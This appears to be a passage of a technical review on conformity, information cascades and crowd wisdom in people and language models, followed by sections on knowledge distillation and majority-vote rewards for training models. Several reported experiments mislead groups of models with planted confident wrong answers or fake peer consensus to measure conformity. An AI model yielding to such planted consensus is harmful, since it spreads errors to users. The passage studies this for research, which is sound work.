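The same formula, which is Condorcet's theorem with three voters, explains why conformity can be useful. If 60 percent of people have found the better behaviour, a newcomer who copies one random person gets it right 60 percent of the time, and one who follows the majority of three random people gets it right 64.8 percent of the time. If only 40 percent have found it, following the majority lowers the newcomer's chance from 40 to 35.2 percent.

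In 1998, Joseph Henrich and Robert Boyd simulated how learning evolves in populations living in places where different behaviours work best. In the simulations, natural selection favoured conformist learning under a wide range of conditions. A migrant who does what most locals do benefits from their experience, if enough of them learned from results rather than from each other. The advantage fades when conditions change and the common behaviour is out of date.

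Experiments have given conflicting results on how often people conform in the strict sense. In 2008, Charles Efferson and colleagues had players choose repeatedly between two technologies, one of which paid better on average. Some players saw their own payoffs, while others saw only how many of the first group had chosen each technology. Part of this second group followed the majority more than proportionally, as the model predicts, and the rest ignored the numbers. Conforming raised earnings considerably, as expected when the people being copied have their own evidence. In 2009, Kimmo Eriksson and Julie Coultas ran an experiment designed to distinguish conformist bias from its opposite, and found that minorities had more influence than their size would suggest, which is the opposite of conformist bias.

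Population-level data can't show whether a majority grew because people conformed or because its behaviour was better and people noticed. *Conformity cannot be identified based on population-level signatures* reached this conclusion using simulations that compared conformist copying with other rules. The slope test for sharpening in language models has the same limitation.

### Information cascades

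Boyd and Richerson's conformists follow a fixed rule, but in 1992 Abhijit Banerjee and, separately, Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed that people who weigh evidence sensibly can also end up copying each other. In these models, people choose in turn. Each has a private clue and sees all earlier choices, but not the clues behind them.

Suppose A and B are equally likely to be right, and each clue points to the right one two times out of three. B is right, but the first two people happen to get clues for A, and both choose it. The third has a clue for B but can infer from their choices that the first two had clues for A. Two clues against one make A the better bet, so the third also chooses A. The third person would have chosen A with either clue, so the fourth learns nothing from that choice and is in the same position the third was. Everyone from then on chooses A,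 even if nearly all their clues point to B.

This is an *information cascade*. If people follow their own clue whenever the evidence is evenly balanced, the cascade ends on the right answer 80 percent of the time. Two clues in a row are both right with probability 4/9 and both wrong with probability 1/9, and otherwise they cancel out and the process starts again. The cascade does better than a person alone, who would be right 67 percent of the time, but a majority vote among 101 people who each kept to their own clue would be right more than 99.9 percent of the time. The cascade does harm by wasting later evidence, so a hundred people may agree when only two clues support them.

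A cascade is also fragile for that reason, as one strong piece of public evidence can outweigh the two clues and reverse it.

Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested the theory in a laboratory in 1997. One urn held two light balls and one dark, and the other held two dark and one light. The experimenters picked an urn out of sight. Participants took turns drawing a ball privately, putting it back and announcing which urn they thought it came from, and they earned money for a correct guess. When the early guesses favored one urn strongly enough to make copying sensible, later participants usually copied them, even when their own ball was evidence for the other urn. In some rounds, the guesses they copied were wrong.

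### Asch's line judgments

In the 1950s, Solomon Asch tested conformity using a task with an obvious answer. A participant had to say which of three lines matched a standard line, after several other people had answered aloud. The others were working for Asch, and on most trials they all gave the same wrong answer. People who did the task alone almost never made a mistake. In the group, participants gave the majority's wrong answer about 32 percent of the time, but 5.5 percent of the time when one other person gave the correct answer, according to figures cited in *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026). About a quarter of participants never went along with the group.

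People may go along with a group because they think the others know something or because they dislike standing out. *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (Becker, 2018) describes a 1955 experiment by Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard that compared people who could see each other with people who answered anonymously. Both groups conformed, but the anonymous group did so significantly less. Dislike of standing out therefore seems to explain only part of the effect.

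In 1996, Rod Bond and Peter Smith pooled 133 studies from 17 countries that had used Asch's task. Conformity in the United States had declined since the 1950s, and it tended to be higher in more collectivist countries.

Asch's experiments did not measure conformist bias in Boyd and Richerson's sense, which is a tendency to follow the majority more often than random copying would. His majority was unanimous, so a learner who copied a random member of the group would have followed it every time. Participants followed it a third of the time, so they were relying mostly on what they saw.

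### When people can see what is popular

In 2006, Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published the *Music Lab* experiment, which in effect ran the same small music market several times. More than 14,000 visitors to a website could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. Some saw only the names of the songs and bands. The rest joined one of eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song.

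Seeing the counts made popular songs more popular and unpopular songs less popular. It also made success less predictable, because different songs became hits in different worlds. Both effects were stronger when the site listed the songs in order of downloads. The researchers measured quality by downloads among visitors who saw no counts. By that measure, the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but songs in between could end up almost anywhere in the rankings. One song that ranked 26th for quality came first in one world and 40th in another.

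So quality still influenced success, most clearly at the extremes. But the measure of quality records what many people liked when they chose separately, so it is closer to the majority-preferred answer than to the better one. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) make the related objection in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* that herding in such markets interferes with any objective measurement of quality.

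In 2013, Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor tested how earlier votes affect later ones on a social news site. They randomly gave new comments one false up-vote, one false down-vote or no false vote. The experiment covered 101,281 comments, and random assignment meant that the groups had the same quality on average. The first reader of a comment with a false up-vote was 32 percent more likely to vote it up, and its final score was 25 percent higher on average. A false down-vote had no such lasting effect because other readers tended to correct it.

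Because of this asymmetry, public ratings can be a misleading measure of quality. Early praise can permanently inflate a score, even if many more people vote later. According to *A normative theory of luck*, the more popular item can even be the worse one when social influence is strong enough.

### Does influence make a crowd less accurate?

Lorenz and colleagues put 144 students in Zurich into groups of twelve and asked them questions with known answers, such as how many murders the Swiss police recorded in 2006. Each student answered each question five times. Between rounds, the students saw the group's average, everyone's estimates or nothing. They earned money only for being close to the truth, so they had no financial reason to agree with the others.

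When students saw other people's estimates, their own moved closer together, but the group did not become significantly more accurate. The true value, which had been near the middle of the group's range, ended up closer to its edge, and the students became more confident.

The researchers quote an identity that helps separate these changes. The average squared error of individuals equals the squared error of the group's average plus the variance of the estimates. Suppose the truth is 100 and two people guess 70 and 110. Their average is 90, so the group's squared error is 100. The variance is 400, and the average individual squared error is 500. If the two then move to 85 and 95, the group's squared error is still 100, but the variance falls to 25 and the average individual squared error to 125. The two people are now much closer to the truth on average, but an outsider who looked at their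 estimates would wrongly conclude that the truth lies between 85 and 95.

If variety falls while the group's error stays the same, individuals must have become more accurate. Becker makes this point against Lorenz and colleagues and cites a reanalysis of their data that confirmed it. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2014) also questioned their result, because earlier research had found that feedback about other people's estimates or arguments improved accuracy.

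Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola then ran a much larger experiment with 1,360 people, published as *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds* (2017). Participants estimated quantities from pictures, such as the calories in a meal, and revised their answers twice. Some worked alone, while others belonged to networks of forty and saw the average answer of the people they were connected to. In one kind of network everyone had the same number of connections, and in the other one person had far more than the rest.

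In groups where everyone had equal connections, the spread of estimates fell by 43 percent, but accuracy improved. Individual error fell by 23 percent on average, and the error of the group's mean fell by 10 percent. People who revised their answers alone reduced their individual error by only 3 percent, and their group averages did not improve significantly.

The group's mean improved because people who started closer to the truth changed their answers less, and so pulled the others towards them. Their answers were usually also closer to their neighbours' answers, but they changed less even after the researchers controlled for this. In networks with a dominant member, that person's first estimate largely decided whether the group got better or worse. Becker attributes the null result in Zurich to the study having too few groups to detect an improvement.

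Whether equal influence helps a group depends on how its members' first estimates are distributed. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed data from 2,885 people in four experiments, including those of Lorenz and Becker. When first estimates included a few wild overestimates, groups did better if influence was more concentrated. An equal average gives the wild guesses their full weight, whereas a randomly chosen influential person is unlikely to have made one. When first estimates were more evenly spread, groups did better with equal influence.

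### Groups of language models

Language models also change their answers when they see what others have said. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, had six recent models fill in a missing word in ten sentences. They repeated each question 100 times to estimate each model's output distribution. They then gave each model two candidate words and two fillers, and told it that other participants had all chosen the candidate it picked less often on its own.

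When the model already used each word at least 5 percent of the time, one other participant raised the share of the less common word by 22 percentage points, and ten raised it by 49. With ten participants, the increase ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Going from five participants to ten made little difference. When the model never used a word unprompted, ten participants shifted its choices by 30 points if the word was close in meaning to the one it used most often, but had no effect if the meanings were far apart.

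Several words could reasonably fill most of the blanks, so the shifts are evidence that the models were influenced, not that their answers got worse. They are also evidence that a reported consensus can pull a model away from its own most common answer. The effect depends on which answer looks popular to the model, which the experimenters decided here.

Soffer and colleagues tested 12 open models on nine tasks whose questions had one correct answer, including a written version of Asch's line-comparison test. They showed the models seven peers who all gave the same wrong answer. On average, the models switched from their own answer to the group's in 13.3 percent of cases. Asking them to reason before answering cut this to 6.7 percent. Telling a model that it belonged to the same group as its peers raised the rate to 16.7 percent, and telling it that the peers belonged to a different group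 lowered it to 7.6 percent. Calling the groups "Blue" and "Green" was enough to produce both effects.

One dissenter reduces conformity far more in people than in these models. In Asch's experiment, a single correct ally nearly ended conformity. In the tests by Soffer and colleagues, a correct ally from the same group as the majority made no significant difference. A correct ally from the other group raised conformity to 21.4 percent when the majority shared the model's own label. In *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, Weng, Chen and Wang (2025) found a similar increase in Qwen2-72B, whose conformity rate rose from 30.0 to 39.9 percent when one of six peers disagreed with the others. Llama3-70B behaved more like a person in their tests, and its rate fell from 69.9 to 32.6 percent as the majority shrank from six to three.

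A population of models can also settle on a shared convention when no experimenter has planted a majority. In 2025, Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli paired up agents from populations of two dozen or more. Each agent picked a name from a list, gained points if its partner picked the same one, and had a record of only its own recent rounds. The population converged on one name. Some names won more often than others even when individual agents had shown no preference at the start, so the bias came from the interaction. A small group of agents that always gave a different name could overturn the convention. *Enhancing the Cohesion and Influence of Minority Opinions Through Clustering* describes a comparable result in groups of 20 to 30 people, where a committed minority well short of half was enough to overturn the convention.

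None of those names was better than another, so agreeing on any of them was a success. On a question of fact, a minority that is right needs a way to get the group to consider its reasons. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) tests one such way. In groups of five models, the researchers gave some members a private message stating confidently that a particular wrong answer was correct. They then compared an ordinary vote with a method in which the five models wrote five shared solutions, taking turns to add at most 100 tokens to each, and then voted on the solutions' answers.

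When three of five Llama-3.3-70B models were misled, the vote was right on 0.8 percent of puzzles about tracking seven objects as they change places, while the shared solutions were right on 89.1 percent. Averaged over five models, six tests and groups with three or four misled members, the shared solutions were more accurate than the vote by 25.1 percentage points. The two methods were about equal when only one or two members were misled. Letting the models read each other's finished answers and revise them helped much less. It was 4.0 points more accurate than the vote when most members were misled and 5.2 points less accurate when few were.

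A better way of counting the answers would not have closed the gap. When five answers split three to two, a rule that uses only the answers cannot reliably tell whether the three or the two are right. Shared reasoning gives the group more information. In a smaller test, the researchers measured how each contribution changed the odds that a separate reading of the text would favour the correct answer. Contributions from models that had not been misled raised those odds by more than the misled models' contributions lowered them, enough for two to outweigh three.

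The experiment's conditions favour the minority. The same Llama model solves 94 percent of the tracking puzzles when it isn't misled, so the misled members could recognise a correct step when they saw one. A group of models that all learned the same mistake from similar text may have no member able to correct it. The method also helped the weakest model little on some tests, and when four of five Mistral models were misled, it did slightly worse than the vote on the tracking puzzles.

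### From crowds to training data

Training a model on another model's answers is like learning from other people's choices without new evidence. Even a million answers give the student model no more evidence about the world than its teacher had, just as the hundredth person in a cascade has no more to go on than the third. But cascades form because people see each other's choices without the evidence behind them. If a teacher model's answers are sampled in proportion to its probabilities, many samples together show how uncertain it is, but that information is lost if it always gives its most probable answer. This analogy suggests that the danger comes more from training on single best answers than from imitation itself.

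The effects of visible popularity carry over to only some forms of training. Ordinary imitation corresponds to D = 0, where frequent answers appear often in the data but get no extra weight for being frequent. A majority-vote reward favors the most frequent answer, which is much closer to a learner who always joins the majority of a sample. Public ratings can introduce the herding that Muchnik and colleagues measured, but annotators who compare two answers without seeing anyone else's choice cannot herd in that way.

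A model in training faces no social pressure, because it has no audience. It also lacks the resistance that protected Becker's crowds, in which accurate people gave way less than inaccurate ones. A standard imitation objective gives mistaken and correct texts the same weight unless developers filter or reweight the data. The prompt experiments are a weaker guide to training than they may seem, because a model that yields to seven peers in one conversation has the same parameters afterwards. Its conformity can affect later models if developers train them on its answers.

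## Does a distilled model overproduce its teacher's common answers?

A student that copies its teacher perfectly gives each answer as often as the teacher does, so distillation doesn't necessarily favour popular answers. But most students are smaller than their teachers and can't copy them perfectly, and developers often alter the teacher's answers before the student trains on them. Whether the student overproduces common answers depends mainly on how much of the teacher's output distribution it receives, the teacher's sampling temperature, whose text the student trains on, and how the training penalises differences between the two models.

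### What the student sees

A teacher's full probabilities contain more information for a student than its written answers do, but storing one for every token in a large vocabulary takes a lot of space, so many developers keep only the most probable ones. Suppose they keep the top two of the answers A, B and C from the earlier example, which have shares of 60, 30 and 10 percent. After rescaling, the shares are 67, 33 and 0 percent. More data doesn't bring C back, because the developers remove it every time. Yuan, Li and Xu (2026), in *Let the Data Decide*, describe an alternative used for Google's Gemma 3 models, in which the developers drew 256 tokens at each position in proportion to the teacher's probabilities, so rare tokens were sometimes included.

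In *off-policy* distillation, the student trains on text that the teacher or a person wrote. In *on-policy* distillation, the student writes its own attempts and the teacher gives its probabilities for the tokens in them, so training corrects the mistakes the student makes. But the on-policy method that needs the least compute scores only the tokens the student wrote, so it doesn't directly make a good answer more likely if the student never tries it.

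### Forward and reverse KL

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, introduced earlier as a measure of how far apart two distributions are, gives different results depending on which distribution comes first. If p is the teacher's probability for an answer and q is the student's, then, summing over all answers,

forward KL = Σ p log(p/q)

reverse KL = Σ q log(q/p)

Forward KL is large when the teacher often gives an answer that the student almost never gives. Reverse KL is large when the student often gives an answer that the teacher almost never gives. Both are zero when the two distributions are identical.

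Suppose a teacher recommends the bus 60 percent of the time, the footpath 39 percent and a closed road 1 percent, and the student is too limited to match these proportions. The student can either put nearly all its probability on one of the two usable routes or spread it evenly over all three.

| Student's shares of bus, footpath and closed road (%) | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 98, 1, 1 | 1.13 | 0.44 |
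| 1, 98, 1 | 2.10 | 0.86 |
| 33, 33, 33 | 0.38 | 0.92 |

For the student that nearly always answers "the bus", forward KL is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.98) + 0.39 × ln(0.39/0.01) + 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.01) = 1.13. The large middle term comes from the footpath, which the student rarely gives as an answer. Reverse KL is 0.98 × ln(0.98/0.6) + 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.39) + 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.01) = 0.44. It is lower because it weights the footpath error by the student's probability of giving that answer, which is only 0.01.

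Minimising forward KL selects the student that spreads its answers, even though that student sends a third of visitors down a closed road, while minimising reverse KL selects the one that nearly always recommends the bus. Neither measure depends on which route is quickest. Reverse KL drops the footpath because the teacher recommends it less often, and would do so even if the footpath were the better route.

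Reverse KL also corrects a neglected answer more slowly than forward KL. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (Luong, Tran and Chen, 2026) gives the slope of each penalty with respect to the student's raw score for an answer. If q is the student's share for that answer and p is the teacher's, the slope is q − p under forward KL and q × (log(q/p) − D) under reverse KL, where D is the reverse KL itself. Suppose the teacher's shares of A, B and C are 60, 30 and 10 percent and the student's are 66.6, 33.3 and 0.1. The slope for C is −0.099 under forward KL and −0.005 under reverse KL. The correction is about twenty times weaker under reverse KL, so an answer that the student has almost stopped giving is hard to recover.

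*Divergence-Routed On-Policy Distillation for Language Models* (2026) looked for this problem in real models by ranking positions in the text by how much teacher and student disagreed, then dividing them into ten equal groups. In the group with the most disagreement, the student's probability for a token was on average 0.406 lower than the teacher's, compared with 0.014 lower in the eighth group. Standard on-policy distillation, which uses reverse KL, narrowed many of the gaps but widened the severe ones.

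### How the choice of divergence changes entropy

*Entropy* measures how spread out a distribution is. It is the sum of −p log p over all answers, where p is each answer's probability, and is zero for a model that always gives the same answer. Shares of 60, 30 and 10 percent have an entropy of 0.90 using natural logarithms. Squaring the shares and rescaling them to total 100 percent lowers the entropy to 0.59.

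Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation*, prove that a student trained with forward KL until it stops improving satisfies

student's entropy = teacher's entropy + remaining forward KL

averaged over the contexts it trained on. So it ends up more spread out than its teacher, by exactly the amount of divergence it failed to remove. The proof considers multiplying all the student's raw scores by a constant, which has the same effect as changing its temperature. At the end of training, a slight change of temperature can't reduce the penalty any further, and that condition yields the equation.

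For example, suppose a student model can't distinguish two questions. The teacher answers "bus" 90 percent of the time on one and 10 percent on the other, and "tram" the rest of the time. The student must give both questions the same distribution of answers, and the best one is 50–50. The teacher's entropy is 0.325 on each question, the remaining forward KL is 0.368, and the student's entropy is their sum, 0.693.

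The added spread may not be useful variety. Here the student gives "the tram" as its answer to the first question more often only because it fails to distinguish that question from the second. Zucchet and Linderman similarly conclude that pretrained models tend to put probability on text outside the data rather than exaggerate what is most common in it.

Ordinary pretraining minimizes forward KL, with the people who wrote the text as the teacher. The equation therefore predicts that a model's entropy on its training text will equal its training loss. Zucchet and Linderman found that the two closely matched in OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and in eight Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion. Because larger models have lower losses, they also have lower entropy. Fine-tuning lowered entropy further despite using forward KL, because the fine-tuning text was less varied. So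 although forward KL makes a student's distribution more spread out than its teacher's, it may still be narrow if the teacher's is.

Reverse KL has no comparable guarantee. In simulations with a small artificial model, students trained with it usually had lower entropy than the teacher. Their entropy was higher than the teacher's when they had too many contexts to learn or the teacher's probabilities were too spread out. The student that confuses two questions is an extreme case of this, because its best answer under reverse KL is also a 50–50 split.

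On-policy distillation trains a student on its own text and usually uses reverse KL divergence, so either could cause a loss of variety. To separate the two, Zucchet and Linderman distilled three Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, into Qwen3-0.6B-Base. In twelve runs, they trained the student on mathematics problems with each combination of teacher, forward or reverse KL, and teacher-written or student-written text. Forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it, with every teacher and both kinds of text. Training on student-written text raised entropy slightly, but the choice of divergence had an effect two to three times as large. The size of the teacher made almost no difference.

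Each combination was run only once per teacher, but the result agrees with experiments by Luong and colleagues, who trained students only on fixed text. In those experiments, students trained with reverse KL gave their chosen token an average probability of 0.91, which was higher than the teacher's average and the 0.75 for students trained with forward KL. Their proportion of distinct two-word sequences was 0.600, compared with 0.755 with forward KL. A second measure of variety, based on the overlap between answers, barely differed between the two.

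The effect on accuracy is less clear. Students trained with reverse KL did slightly better than the starting model on MATH500, a mathematics test, and those trained with forward KL did worse when Zucchet and Linderman sampled the students at temperature 1. At a temperature of 0.6, all twelve students scored between 43.0 and 46.3 percent, compared with 42.9 for the starting model. This suggests that some of the variety forward KL added consisted of mistakes that a lower temperature removes. Zucchet and Linderman did not tune the training for accuracy, so their results do not establish which divergence produces better students.

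### Learning from a teacher at low temperature

If each route is a single token, a teacher that writes at temperature ½ gives A, B and C the squared shares from the earlier example, about 78, 20 and 2 percent. A student that copies this text perfectly gives the same shares at temperature 1. Lowering the student's temperature to ½ squares the shares again, giving A 94 percent, B 6 percent and C less than 0.1 percent. In the town where the footpath is best, this second squaring lowers mean quality from 6.26 to 6.06.

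Hinton and colleagues applied the same high temperature to teacher and student during training, then returned the student to temperature 1. A student that matches its teacher exactly at the high temperature also matches it at 1, so this method does not by itself change each answer's share. Many language-model developers change only the teacher's temperature, and the student then learns the changed shares.

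Cha and Cho (2025), in *Why Knowledge Distillation Works in Generative Models*, tested the effect of a sharper teacher with a chain of three models. They used SmolLM2-1.7B as a stand-in for the true distribution of text and had it write ten million passages, each beginning with "The". They trained a 360-million-parameter model on those passages, then had it write ten million more at each of four temperatures. They trained a separate 135-million-parameter model on each of those four sets.

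Here, *precision* is the average log-probability that the 1.7B model gave to the student's text, and *recall*, or coverage, is the average log-probability that the student gave to the 1.7B model's text. For both, figures closer to zero are better.

| Text used to train the 135M student | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 360M teacher at temperature 0.8 | −0.79 | −4.35 |
| 360M teacher at temperature 0.875 | −2.24 | −4.24 |
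| 360M teacher at temperature 0.95 | −3.73 | −4.09 |
| 360M teacher at temperature 1 | −4.52 | −4.05 |
| 1.7B model's own text | −5.60 | −4.01 |

Each drop in the teacher's temperature raised precision and lowered coverage. Cha and Cho treat precision as a measure of quality, but it measures how predictable the student's text is to another model, as perplexity does. The table is therefore good evidence that a lower-temperature teacher makes a student favour common text, but weak evidence that the text improves. The experiment also covers only pretraining.

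A sharper teacher may still help a student that is too small to learn everything. In a simulation by Cha and Cho, the true data formed eight clusters, but the student could represent only one. When trained directly on the data, it settled in the middle, where there was almost no data. They then trained it on a teacher with four clusters, the largest holding 33 percent of the probability and the next largest 26 percent. They sharpened the teacher until the largest cluster held nearly all the probability. The student learned that cluster well, and precision rose from −20.26 to −0.70, but coverage fell from −2.64 to −42.45.

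On tests with independently correct answers, students do not do best when a very low temperature concentrates the teacher's probability on its most likely outputs. *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026) used on-policy distillation to train a 1.7-billion-parameter student, setting the teacher's temperature to 0.2 and the student's to 1. Training became unstable, and the student did worse on the 2024 AIME than when both temperatures were 1. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) compared five teacher temperatures and found that intermediate ones produced the most accurate students, although it ran each only once. *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning* (2026) combined answers generated at low and high temperatures so that the student would also see some of the teacher's rarer answers. It reports better results when this is used with a method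 for selecting training examples.

### Training on voted or filtered answers

A majority vote can also sharpen the teacher's answers before the student learns from them. If developers sample the teacher five times, keep the most frequent answer and break ties at random, the shares of A, B and C become about 75, 22 and 3 percent. With twenty-five samples, A's share rises to about 95 percent. A student that learns these shares exactly adds no sharpening of its own, but it gives A far more often than the original teacher does. This differs from a majority-vote reward, which acts on the model's own answers during training.

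Filtering for correct answers instead increases their share without changing how common they are relative to each other. If A is wrong and B and C are right, the filter removes A and leaves B three times as common as C, as before. Keeping only one correct answer per question is more like a vote, because the one kept will usually be B.

Filters can also favour certain questions without the developers intending it. In their Qwen3 experiments, Zucchet and Linderman discarded any teacher solution that did not reach a marked final answer within 4,096 tokens. About two thirds of the solutions remained, and these overrepresented problems the teacher could solve concisely. A student trained on this set therefore trains on fewer long solutions, including correct ones, than the teacher would normally write.

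In *self-distillation*, a model acts as its own teacher when given extra information, such as a correct solution. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) reports a study which found that showing the teacher a correct solution could widen the difference in probability between equally correct ways of solving a problem. The student did about as well on a single attempt as a model trained by reinforcement learning, but was less likely to find a correct answer in sixteen attempts. Showing several correct solutions did not fully close the gap. Training on correct examples can therefore still make a model favour one good method over others.

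The choice of divergence can make this worse. In self-distillation on chemistry questions with Olmo 3 7B, Zucchet and Linderman found that reverse KL caused entropy to collapse. Entropy also collapsed when the teacher was updated to match the student at every step, because each loss of variety carried over to the next teacher. Updating the teacher slowly prevented the collapse. When entropy did not collapse, the choice of settings changed accuracy by only a few percentage points.

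### Were the lost answers good ones?

*Influence-Directed Distillation* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether students lose correct solutions by counting how often at least one of sixteen attempts was correct. The students were Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the teachers were the same models after extra reinforcement learning on mathematics. Because the students were as large as their teachers, a lack of capacity is unlikely to explain any loss.

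The table averages their results over four mathematics contests. It also includes two attempts to preserve variety. One adds a general reward for entropy, and the other, from *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026), adds forward KL at tokens where the teacher is uncertain.

| Model | 4B, one attempt | 4B, any of sixteen | 8B, one attempt | 8B, any of sixteen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
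| Student before distillation | 19.6% | 47.3% | 23.3% | 40.0% |
| Teacher | 42.2% | 67.5% | 47.6% | 67.5% |
| Standard on-policy distillation | 41.0% | 63.6% | 46.4% | 65.0% |
| With a reward for entropy | 40.9% | 64.2% | 46.0% | 65.7% |
| With forward KL where the teacher is uncertain | 42.1% | 65.9% | 47.7% | 67.6% |
| Influence-directed distillation | 42.2% | 68.4% | 47.8% | 70.0% |

After standard distillation, the 4B student was 1.2 percentage points behind its teacher on a single attempt and 3.9 points behind over sixteen. Because the sixteen-attempt figure counts only correct answers, the larger gap means the student failed to learn some of the teacher's rarer good solutions. But it solved many more problems in sixteen attempts than it had before distillation, so it gained more good answers than it missed. The contests are small, so a gap of a few points is only a handful of problems.

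*Visualizing Distribution Coverage in Generative Diffusion Models* (2026) found a similar trade-off in image and video generators. Some training objectives improved the first attempt but reduced the chance of success over many attempts, while others preserved more of the teacher's range.

Studies of distillation during pretraining conflict. Yuan and colleagues compared a student that learned from the next token in the original text with one that learned from a teacher's probabilities. The student without a teacher did better on hard reasoning and mathematics, and its lead grew as the models made more attempts, while the distilled student did better on tests of common sense and finding facts. But they also cite a study by Goyal and colleagues in which distillation made a model's answers more varied and helped it benefit from extra attempts.

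Wang wants researchers to report what students lose, but accepts that some of a teacher's behaviour is not worth preserving. Text that the teacher has memorised word for word is a clear example. In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained a 12-billion-parameter teacher on a million web passages, then trained a 1.4-billion-parameter student on the same passages using forward KL. They gave each model the first 50 tokens of a passage and checked whether it reproduced the next 50 exactly when it always chose the most probable token.

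The teacher reproduced 1,955 passages that an ordinarily trained model of the student's size did not. The student reproduced 18 of them, or 0.9 percent, yet predicted unseen text slightly better than the ordinarily trained model did. In this case, the student mostly failed to reproduce continuations made up of the teacher's most probable tokens, which is the opposite of overproducing its common answers. Students trained on the teacher's written text instead of its probabilities reproduced 2.7 times as many passages that only the teacher had memorised.

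### Keeping more of the teacher's variety

Distillation can sometimes preserve variety without reducing accuracy. Yang and colleagues found that much of the loss of variety came from a very large number of small updates to tokens on which teacher and student already almost agreed. Raising the probability of a token that is already likely narrows the distribution and teaches the student little. Their method weakens the updates that reduce entropy, especially where the models agree, and leaves the large corrections almost unchanged. For both students, it raised sixteen-attempt accuracy by about five points over standard distillation and single-attempt accuracy by more than one point. It did worse in one of the eight single-attempt comparisons, by 0.2 points.

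A general reward for entropy helped much less. It raised sixteen-attempt accuracy by about 0.6 points and slightly lowered single-attempt accuracy, probably because it encourages unlikely tokens whether or not they lead to a correct solution.

Another approach is to change reverse KL itself. Luong and colleagues found that it keeps raising the target token's probability past the teacher's as long as the other tokens' probabilities don't match. Their modified version removes this pressure and gives the other tokens a fixed weight. When they distilled OPT-6.7B into OPT-1.3B, the student's average score for overlap with reference answers rose from 21.07 to 23.11, compared with 20.91 for forward KL. The proportion of distinct two-word sequences rose only from 0.601 to 0.622, about a seventh of the way back to forward KL's 0.755. Overlap is an imperfect measure of quality, because a good answer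 in different words gets little credit.

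## What happens when a model is rewarded for agreeing with its own majority?

A distilled model learns its answers from a teacher, whereas a model trained with a majority-vote reward supplies its own labels. Training treats the model's most frequent answer to a question as correct, so developers can use questions that nobody has answered. When that answer is wrong, training rewards the mistake. Yet models trained this way have also improved on questions where their most frequent answer used to be wrong, so the reward does more than strengthen answers that were already popular.

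### How the reward works

Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, introduced a widely studied version called test-time reinforcement learning. It trains a model directly on the unlabelled questions that the model has to answer. Each round has four steps:

1. The model writes a group of answers to each question.
2. A program counts the final answers and takes the most frequent one as the label.
3. Answers that match the label get a reward of 1, and all others get 0.
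4. Training makes the rewarded answers more likely and the others less likely, and the next round starts from the updated model.

The label can change from round to round, because each vote uses new samples.

Many studies carry out the last step with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which scores each answer relative to its group. According to the survey by Yang and colleagues, GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from the answer's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the right answer to a question is 42, and a model answers 40 three times and 42 twice. The majority label is 40, so each 40 earns a reward of 1 and each 42 earns 0, with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.49. Each 40 therefore scores (1 − 0.6)/0.49 = +0.82, and each 42 scores (0 − 0.6)/0.49 = −1.22. With the true label, each 40 would score −0.82 and each 42 would score +1.22, so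 the wrong label reverses the sign of every score. If all five answers agree, they all score zero and the question has no effect on training.

### Training on a single question

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40 percent of the time and gives one particular wrong answer the other 60 percent. By the same arithmetic as in Condorcet's theorem, the wrong answer wins a vote of five samples 68 percent of the time. If training raises its share to 70 percent, it wins 84 percent of votes, and at a share of 90 percent it wins 99 percent. The right answer can win some early votes and may become the majority answer, but each win for the wrong answer makes its next win more likely.

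*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides label errors into those caused by the luck of a small sample and those that occur because the model's most likely answer is wrong. Taking more samples removes only the first kind. When the most likely answer is wrong, more samples make a wrong label even more likely, as in the earlier voting examples. Such errors generally can't be detected without outside information, because a confident wrong majority looks the same as a confident right one.

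*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) states a general proposition that, under a majority-vote reward, the probability of the model's most likely answer converges to 1 as training proceeds. If that answer is wrong, the reward rises while the model gets worse.

The proposition ignores random variation in small samples, and it holds exactly only without a KL penalty. If the penalty's weight, beta, is 1 and training always rewards the same answer, that answer's probability rises from 60 percent to about 80 percent and settles there. With beta at 0.1, it ends above 99.9 percent.

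On a single question, training makes one answer about as good as a vote among many, much as sampling at a temperature near zero does. If this held for every question in a test, a model's accuracy after training could not exceed its majority-vote accuracy before training.

### Improvement followed by collapse

TTRL has far exceeded that limit. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, point to a result for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH-500 test. The majority answer among 64 samples was right on 66.4 percent of the problems before training and 85.2 percent afterwards. After training, even the model's single answers were more accurate on average than its original majority vote. Learning on some questions must therefore have changed the majority answer on others.

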